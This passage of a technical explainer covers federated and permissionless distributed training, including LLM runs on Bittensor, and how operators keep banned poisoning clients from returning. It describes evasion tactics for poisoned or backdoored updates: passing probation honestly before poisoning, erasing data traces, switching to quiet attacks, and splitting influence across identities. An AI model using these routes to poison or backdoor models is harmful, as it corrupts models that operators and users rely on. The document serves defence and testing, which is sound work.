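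A federated operator could instead test newcomers' updates on public examples, as OpenCLAW-Nexus does, and keep each newcomer's updates out of the model until several had passed. This would delay a returning attacker, but the test would check only whether updates seemed useful. An attacker could pass by sending good updates trained on a small, clean dataset, then start poisoning.

### Fees, deposits and puzzles

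Charging for entry does not require anyone to inspect a client's work. The main options differ in how much of the burden falls on honest newcomers.

| Entry cost | What an honest newcomer loses | What a banned adversary loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration fee | The whole fee | The whole fee | Deters poor participants before rich attackers |
| Deposit | Use of the money, and the deposit itself after a mistaken ban | The whole deposit | An attacker may leave before anyone catches it |
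| One-off puzzle | The computing | The computing | One fast machine can solve many in turn |
| Probation with checked work | Computing and time | Computing and time | Validators must be able to check the work |

Friedman and Resnick show that an entry fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating can keep poor players out. In one of their examples, players stay for ten periods on average, and a rich player minds losing money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. A lifetime of cooperation is worth 10 to each, so a poor player will not pay a fee above 10. Cheating gains a player 1, but a cheater who stays in the game, which happens with probability 0.9, must pay the fee again. To deter the rich, the fee $F$ must therefore satisfy $0.9 \times 0.01F \geq 1$, so it must be at least about 111.

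A deposit is fairer than a fee if the detector is accurate. Suppose the operator of a 16-peer BTARD run wants each bad gradient to cost an attacker \$10. If each attacking identity sends 28 bad gradients, the operator has to take about \$280 per identity. A fee would charge every honest newcomer that amount. If 1% of honest peers are banned by mistake, a deposit would cost them an average of \$2.80 each, plus the use of the money during the run.

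Deposits require someone to decide who forfeits them. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees for that reason, since internet users often distrust central authorities. The timing of refunds also matters. An attacker that sends 20 bad gradients and then withdraws has about a 49% chance of getting its \$280 back. The operator could hold deposits for some time after a peer leaves and run further checks, provided it keeps the old model versions that validators need.

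Puzzles need no payment system or judge, but they waste computation. Friedman and Resnick object similarly to slow registration, which discourages name changes by wasting everyone's time.

### What open training networks charge

Several groups have trained large language models over the internet on other people's hardware. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Psyche Consilience accepted only approved participants. Whether an excluded participant can return to such a run depends on whoever maintains the list of approved participants, much as it does in a hospital consortium.

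Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was trained without a list of approved participants. The training ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own token for AI work. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 processors, which makes spare identities expensive if each has to do real work. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's centrally trained LLaMA-2-70B. A training run with open admission can therefore produce a competitive model, but the score does not measure how well the run would have withstood a determined saboteur.

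The run used an admission and reward system called Gauntlet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's first use, which was to train a smaller model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could register without approval. Every participant started with a score of zero, and only the 15 with the highest scores contributed to the model in each round. A banned or badly rated participant could escape a negative score by re-registering, but would gain no immediate influence.

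Gauntlet gave scores only to participants whose updates reduced the model's error. It also assigned each participant its own data and checked whether the participant's updates helped more on that data than on other examples. This made it harder to register several identities and send the same update from each. As with probation, newcomers had to work before their updates counted, but how long they waited depended on how good their competitors were.

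Gauntlet discourages people from splitting their hardware between identities, because its rewards rise with the square of the difference between a participant's score and the lowest score. If scores rose in proportion to computing power, one identity with ten processors would earn ten times as much as ten identities with one processor each combined. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, a 2025 design for another part of Bittensor, makes rewards proportional to work, which removes the penalty for splitting.

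A saboteur who does not care about the money has different incentives. In the smaller run, each of the top 15 participants had the same weight in the model, so eight identities among them would form a majority. To win those places, the identities would still have to do enough good work to outrank honest participants. Gauntlet also scaled every update to the same size, but Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape detection, and that a bad update may enter the model before the system can lower its sender's score.

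Bittensor also charges for registration. Its networks typically have 256 places, of which validators can take up to 64, as Learn Bittensor's *Mining in Bittensor* explains. A new registration displaces nobody while there are free places, according to Bittensor's guide for participants. When all the places are taken, it displaces the lowest-ranked participant, unless that participant is still in the protected period after its own registration. This differs from a ban because a participant loses its place for ranking last and can pay to register again. The network does not refund the first fee, according to Taostats, a site that tracks Bittensor.

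According to Taostats' *Neuron Registration*, the price rises with each registration and then decays, halving after a set interval. This makes it expensive to buy many identities at once but does little against an adversary that replaces them one at a time. If each registration raised the price by half, ten identities bought in quick succession would cost as much as 113 at the starting price. If the buyer instead waited about 0.6 of the halving interval between purchases, the price would return to its starting level each time, and the ten would cost only ten times that price.

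Other designs rely on deposits. *MAGNET* (2026), a proposed network for training specialised models, combines fees for registering data with "slashing", which confiscates part or all of a participant's stake depending on the offence. Its developers have tested the software but have not yet run it on a public network with real adversaries. In July 2026, a draft of Bittensor's documentation described turning part of its registration fee into a recoverable deposit. That would make entry cheaper for honest participants, but an adversary could also recover its deposit by leaving before the network detected its attack.

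## Recognising a returning client, limiting its damage and testing the system

Some excluded clients will get past any fee, credential check or waiting period. But a returning client still has to send updates, which carry traces of the data it trained on. If those traces are distinctive enough, the server might recognise the client under its new identity. Otherwise, the operator has to limit what any newcomer can do and repair any damage that still occurs.

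### Traces of a client's data

Someone who mostly photographs cars will update an image classifier differently from someone who photographs food. *Understanding and Controlling Deanonymization in Federated Learning* (Orekondy, Oh and colleagues, first released in 2018) tested whether a server could use such differences to identify anonymous clients. Each simulated user had two devices, one with data the server already knew and one with private data. A small neural network learned to identify users from the first device's updates and was then tested on the second's. The table shows how often its first guess was right.

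| Data | Users | Known data drawn at random | Known data from an earlier period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPA (photographs) | 53 | 84.7% | 40.0% (different albums) | 2% |
| OpenImages (photographs) | 327 | 51.9% | 31.9% | 0.3% |
| Blog posts | 55 | 50.1% | 47.6% | 2% |
| Yelp reviews | 118 | 25.2% | 18.9% | 1% |

A network trained on updates from early in the run could still identify users near the end, so a long absence would not necessarily hide a returning client.

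In these tests, the server had known data for every user. After a ban, it has only the banned client's old updates, and the newcomer may be a user it has never seen. Orekondy and colleagues came closer to this situation with a second network, which compares two updates and estimates whether they came from the same user. On users it had never seen, this network scored 1.5 times chance for PIPA and 1.8 times for OpenImages, which is weak grounds for a lasting ban.

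Later researchers got more striking results on an easier problem, linking updates from the same client while it stays in the run. In *Fingerprint Attack*, Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko (2023) trained a language model with 20 clients, each holding text on one topic. They paired each round's updates with the next round's so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, and this grouped every update with the correct client. The grouping was less accurate with 70 clients.

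But their pairing method would not detect re-entry. If the server bans one of the 20 clients and a stranger takes its place, the method matches each of the other 19 to its own earlier identity. It then links the stranger to the banned client, because that client is the only one left unmatched.

*IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) used 200 clients, of which 20 took part in each round. The server linked updates nearly perfectly when clients sent them unaltered. When clients added noise for privacy, the server matched only 18% of updates correctly, but this rose to 76% after it trained a network to remove the noise. Here too, the server chose among updates from a known set of clients.

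### Matching newcomers to banned clients

Even a good matching test would flag many honest newcomers. Suppose it recognises 80% of returning clients and wrongly matches an honest newcomer to any given banned client 1% of the time. With 20 banned clients, an honest newcomer has an 18% chance of matching at least one of them. If 100 clients join and five are returning adversaries, the test flags about four of the five adversaries and about 17 of the 95 honest clients.

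A returning adversary can also remove the traces. When Orekondy and colleagues replaced each user's data with a random sample of everyone's, identification fell almost to chance. They also proposed a milder protection, in which users add outside examples on one randomly chosen topic. When users added half as many examples as they started with, the identification score on OpenImages fell by 75%, with little effect on the model's accuracy. This protection was designed for honest users, but a banned client could use it too.

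A returning client may avoid recognition just by changing its attack. Szeląg and colleagues simulated reconnecting clients that first sent random noise and then switched to a stealthy attack. Because random noise contains no trace of anyone's data, the old updates would have given the server very little to match. Recognition probably works best on clients that don't try to hide, including honest ones that register again after a mistaken ban.

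Storing the evidence need not take much space. *TinyGuard* (2026) reduces each update to a few statistics, such as its overall size and how much of the change falls in each layer. It uses these statistics to find malicious updates, but nobody has shown that they can identify a returning client.

Recognition is harder to reconcile with privacy, because a server that can recognise a banned client can also track honest ones. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) treats unlinkable updates as a protection in their own right, and describes clients passing updates to one another so that the server cannot build profiles. *BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026) uses signatures that reveal when one client submits two updates in the same round but cannot be linked across rounds. Secure aggregation does not fully prevent linking. *Gradient Disaggregation* shows that a server can sometimes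 separate individual updates from repeated sums by using routine device statistics to work out who took part in each round. An operator that did this to catch banned clients would break its promise of privacy to all the others.

Some defences work without recognising a returning client. Riya and colleagues protect clients by shuffling each parameter's values among several updates, which reduces the accuracy of linking updates to a client almost to chance. The shuffle leaves the set of values for each parameter unchanged, so an unweighted coordinate-wise median gives the same result before and after it. Krum would no longer work properly, because it needs each client's update intact.

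An operator who compares newcomers with banned clients should treat a match as a reason for a longer probation or a phone call. A consortium can include this comparison in its agreement, but phone users who were promised anonymity have not consented to it.

### Capping what newcomers contribute

If the server cannot tell which newcomers are returning adversaries, it can limit the influence of all newcomers together. Suppose they may supply at most 10% of the weight in any round. The server averages the established clients' updates and the newcomers' updates separately, then combines them:

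$$\Delta = 0.9\,\Delta_{\text{established}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{new}}$$

If newcomers would ordinarily have less than 10% of the weight, they keep their ordinary share.

The cap also needs a limit on update size, because a client with a tenth of the weight can send an update ten times as large. In the one-parameter example, suppose a round has 50 established clients that send 1.0 and 50 newcomers, all controlled by one adversary, that send −9. A size limit of 1.5 turns each −9 into −1.5.

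| Protection | Combined update |
|---|---|
| None | −4.0 |
| 10% cap only | 0.0 |
| Size limit only | −0.25 |
| Both | 0.75 |

With both protections, the model moves in the right direction at three quarters of its normal speed. Creating more identities does not help the adversary, because the identities all share the same 10%.

Robust aggregation can then deal with bad clients among the established ones, but bad newcomers within the cap can use up part of its tolerance. If all the newcomers are bad and so is a fraction $a$ of the established weight, the total bad share is $0.1 + 0.9a$. A weighted median works only if this share is below one half, so $a$ must be below 44%. A trimmed mean that discards 20% at each end can remove all the bad values only if $a$ is at most 11%.

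The cap has to hold in every round, since a low average can include a few rounds with many malicious clients. *FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested attackers that were absent from most rounds but made up half the clients in about one round in ten. These attackers supplied only about 5% of all updates, yet the median and the trimmed mean failed to prevent the damage. Both rules worked much better when only one of the ten clients in an attacked round was malicious, which is the most a 10% cap would allow.

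The cap also reduces the influence of honest newcomers. If the 50 newcomers in the example were honest, each would count for only a ninth as much as an established client, even though a new hospital might be the only one with cases of a rare disease. At the start of a run every client is new, so the operator needs a founding group whose identities it has checked by other means.

An adversary can also keep spare identities until their newcomer period ends. This is harder if the operator measures the period in accepted updates rather than days, because the adversary must then do useful work with every spare identity. The operator can also limit how many newcomers become established at once.

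The server has no history for a newcomer, but it can compare the newcomer with other clients. *FedLNS* (2026), a defence for language models, compares the changes in each client's normalisation layers (which keep the values inside a network in a stable range) with a reference built from clients the server has seen before. This could work on a newcomer's first update if the reference does not include too many of the adversary's earlier identities.

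### Whether to announce a ban

A server can exclude a client without telling it, by accepting its updates and discarding them. The adversary has no reason to replace the excluded identity until it notices. Suppose new identities are free and immediate, the server takes five rounds to catch each one, and the adversary takes another 20 to notice that its updates no longer count. Its updates then count in only 5 of every 25 rounds, or 20% of the run, instead of every round. Hiding the exclusion also makes it harder for the adversary to work out the detection rule by seeing which updates lead to a ban.

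How long the deception lasts depends on the number of clients. In a consortium of ten equally weighted hospitals, each update should move the average by a tenth of the update's size, so a hospital could soon notice that its contribution was missing. The owner of a phone that is one of 1,000 clients in a round probably could not detect this. An adversary that has planted a backdoor can also check for the deception by testing whether the backdoor works.

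Hiding exclusion from clients does not stop free riders or those trying to infer other people's data, because both want the model and still receive it. The server could send them an old version, but an adversary with a second identity could detect this by comparing the models the two identities receive.

The main objection to silent bans is that they harm honest clients. A hospital excluded because its patients are unusual would keep spending money on training, not knowing that it had a ban to appeal. The model would also be trained without its patients' data, while the hospital believed it was contributing.

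Delaying ban notices is a reasonable compromise for phones. If the server announced all bans once a week, an adversary that had varied its updates during the week would not know which one had exposed it, and an honest client would wait at most a week before it could appeal. Hospitals should be told immediately, because there are few enough of them for someone to review each case, and a slow approval process already delays their return.

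### Damage that outlasts the client

Removing a client does not remove what it has already done to the model. Sun and colleagues explain why honest training may fail to correct the damage. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference that the attack has made to the parameters by round $t$. If each client takes one training step per round, their estimate simplifies to

$$\delta_t = (I - \eta H)\,\delta_{t-1}$$

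where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the honest clients' error curves in each direction. Where the curvature is zero, nothing pulls the model back.

Suppose an attack shifts two parameters by 3 each, the learning rate is 0.1, and the honest clients' error has a curvature of 1 for the first parameter and 0 for the second. After 20 honest rounds, the first parameter is off by 0.36, while the second is still off by 3. Backdoors on rare inputs tend to last for a similar reason.

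In FL-WBC, honest clients disturb these flat directions during local training by adding random noise to parameters whose gradients barely change from step to step. In tests on pictures of clothing and everyday objects, attackers tried to make the model misclassify one chosen image. With FL-WBC, the attack's effect wore off within one round when clients had similar data and within five when their data differed, and accuracy fell by less than 5%. With a trimmed mean alone, the effect lasted more than ten rounds, even when the server discarded 80% of the values.

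The method has to run on the clients, so it depends on most of them using the modified software. It also works only if the adversary stays away long enough. If an identity attacks for $D$ rounds, its successor waits $W$ rounds and damage takes $R$ rounds to fade, the share of rounds in which the model is damaged is about

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{D+R}{D+W}\right)$$

With $D = 5$ and $W = 50$, the adversary attacks in 9% of rounds. The model is damaged in 18% of rounds if recovery takes five rounds, and in every round if recovery takes 50.

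### Rebuilding a model from stored updates

The safest repair is to train again from the beginning without the excluded clients, but this makes all the others repeat their work. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, let the server do most of it. During the original run, the server stores every version of the model and every client's update. After a ban, it restarts from the initial model and estimates what each remaining client would have sent:

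$$\hat{g}_t = \bar{g}_t + \tilde{H}_t\,(\hat{w}_t - \bar{w}_t)$$

Here $\bar{g}_t$ is the client's stored update for round $t$, $\bar{w}_t$ is the original model in that round, and $\hat{w}_t$ is the model being rebuilt. $\tilde{H}_t$ is an estimate of how that client's updates respond to changes in the model. When Cao and colleagues replayed the stored updates without the correction, the rebuilt models were little better than random guessing.

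Estimation errors accumulate, so the server requests real updates from clients in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five. It also requests them whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. The fixed schedule requires real updates in about 222 of 2,000 rounds, an 89% reduction, which agrees with the 88% to 89% that Cao and colleagues measured.

In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked every time, even though the server combined updates using a trimmed mean. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary images. FedRecover also matched full retraining when the detector had missed up to half of the attackers, except under plain averaging, where it no longer did so once the detector had missed 40% or more.

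Cao and colleagues estimate that storing the updates from a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds would take 100 terabytes, even for a small image model. The archive would also be valuable to anyone who broke into the server later. The method is incompatible with secure aggregation, because the server never has individual updates to store.

### Finding out whose updates to remove

Repair depends on knowing which clients did the damage. In *Never Too Late* (2022), Zeng, Zhou and colleagues simulated three attackers among 100 clients that poisoned the model in only five rounds, with pauses in between. The backdoor worked about 94% of the time, and an existing detector raised no alarm. The researchers therefore start from an input that has triggered the backdoor in use, and search the stored models for the rounds in which the model's response to that input shifted. Clients that took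 part in many of those rounds become suspects. The method identified about 80% of attack rounds but only about 50% of attackers. Removing the suspicious updates eliminated the backdoor but reduced performance by 5% to 6%.

Counting appearances would not expose an adversary that used a new identity for each attack, because no identity would appear twice. FLForensics, the newer method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, instead uses models and updates saved at checkpoints to score each client's influence on the wrong answer, then separates clients with high scores from those with low scores. Spreading an attack over ten identities would leave each with roughly a tenth of the influence, which might hide them among honest clients. Against either tactic, the operator may do better to identify the bad rounds and discard every newcomer's update from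 those rounds.

### Why repair recurs

Each successful return can force the server to repair the model again. Suppose the server catches a new identity every 200 rounds in a run of 2,000 and uses FedRecover each time to rebuild the model from the beginning. The ten rebuilds replay 11,000 rounds in total. Clients have to compute about 1,325 of these, which adds about two thirds to their work for the whole run.

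The operator can reduce the extra computation by using the date on which each identity joined. Cao and colleagues start rebuilding from the initial model because the server does not know when an attack began, but an identity's attack cannot have begun before its first accepted update. If each rebuild started at that update and covered only 200 rounds, clients would compute about 425 extra rounds in all. Starting there works only if earlier repairs were complete and the new identity acted alone.

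FedRecover keeps newcomers out while it runs, because it can estimate updates only for clients with a stored history. But spare identities that the adversary enrolled before the repair have a history, and can poison the rounds in which the server requests real updates. The adversary can also return as soon as normal training resumes, so an operator who has repaired the model twice should probably fix the admission process before repairing it again.

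### Testing a deployment by simulation

An operator can estimate how well these measures work together before relying on them.

1. Measure the price and delay of a new identity. Staff can apply for a second one through the normal process and record what it costs, how long it takes and how many one person can hold at once.
2. Build a simulation with the real aggregation rule, selection rate, ban rule, newcomer cap and repair method. Divide the data among simulated clients as unevenly as in the real system.
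3. Run it without an attack, to find the normal accuracy and the number of honest clients the server bans by mistake.
4. Add an adversary with a fixed budget, and make it pay and wait for each identity.
5. Let it change its behaviour. It should at least try repeating a loud attack, switching to a quiet one, leaving before it is due for a ban, and saving a spare identity for the final round.
6. Repeat every run with different random seeds, then with new identities at half the measured price and half the delay.

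A returning client can cause damage by changing its identity or by changing its attack, so the test should vary the two separately, and four runs are enough to do this. The reconnecting-clients experiment did not vary them separately.

| Run | Can banned clients return? | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Loud throughout |
| B | Yes | Loud throughout |
| C | No | Quiet throughout |
| D | Yes | Loud, then quiet after the first ban |

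The difference between A and B is the effect of re-entry alone. C shows what a quiet attacker can do with its first identity, and D shows whether combining re-entry with a quiet attack is worse than either alone.

For each run, the operator should record the number of attacked rounds, the final accuracy, the total resources the adversary used and the number of honest clients lost. The final evaluation should measure accuracy on rare classes and test for backdoors. Recording how long the damage lasts after each ban also helps.

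The worst result across attack strategies matters more than the average, because a real adversary will choose the most effective one. A few runs in which the defence succeeds are weak evidence that it is reliable. If a backdoor fails in all of 20 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Signs that exclusion is failing

Once the system is running, the number of bans per round over time is one of the best indicators of whether banned clients are returning. Suppose there are 20 attackers and the server catches each with a probability of 10% per round. If banned clients stay out, the server bans about two in the first round and only about one every ten rounds by round 30. If they return at once under new identities, it continues to ban about two per round.

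Mistaken bans can also produce a steady rate. A server that wrongly bans 0.5% of 400 honest clients each round also makes two bans per round, at least until it has lost many of them. The ages of the banned identities help distinguish mistakes from re-entry, because mistakes should affect old and new clients alike, while re-entry concentrates bans among recent arrivals.

Other signs deserve investigation:

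- **Registrations rise shortly after bans**, especially after the server announces several at once.
- **New identities cluster.** They join together, send similar updates or share patterns of network traffic. *UnlinkableDFL* (2026) lists packet timings and routes among the traces that can identify participants. A hospital group that enrols all its clinics in one week would look similar, so a cluster is a reason to ask questions.
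- **Many clients leave just before they are due for a ban**, which suggests that someone knows the rule.
- **Recovery gets weaker.** Accuracy improves after each ban but stops at a lower level than before, as it did under Krum in the reconnecting-clients experiment.
- **The same fault returns after a repair**, such as a backdoor with the same trigger.

None of these signs will expose an adversary that replaces one identity at a time and keeps its updates inconspicuous. To check for this weakness, an operator can regularly have a member of staff enrol a harmless test client, have the server ban it, and then see whether it can rejoin without anyone noticing.
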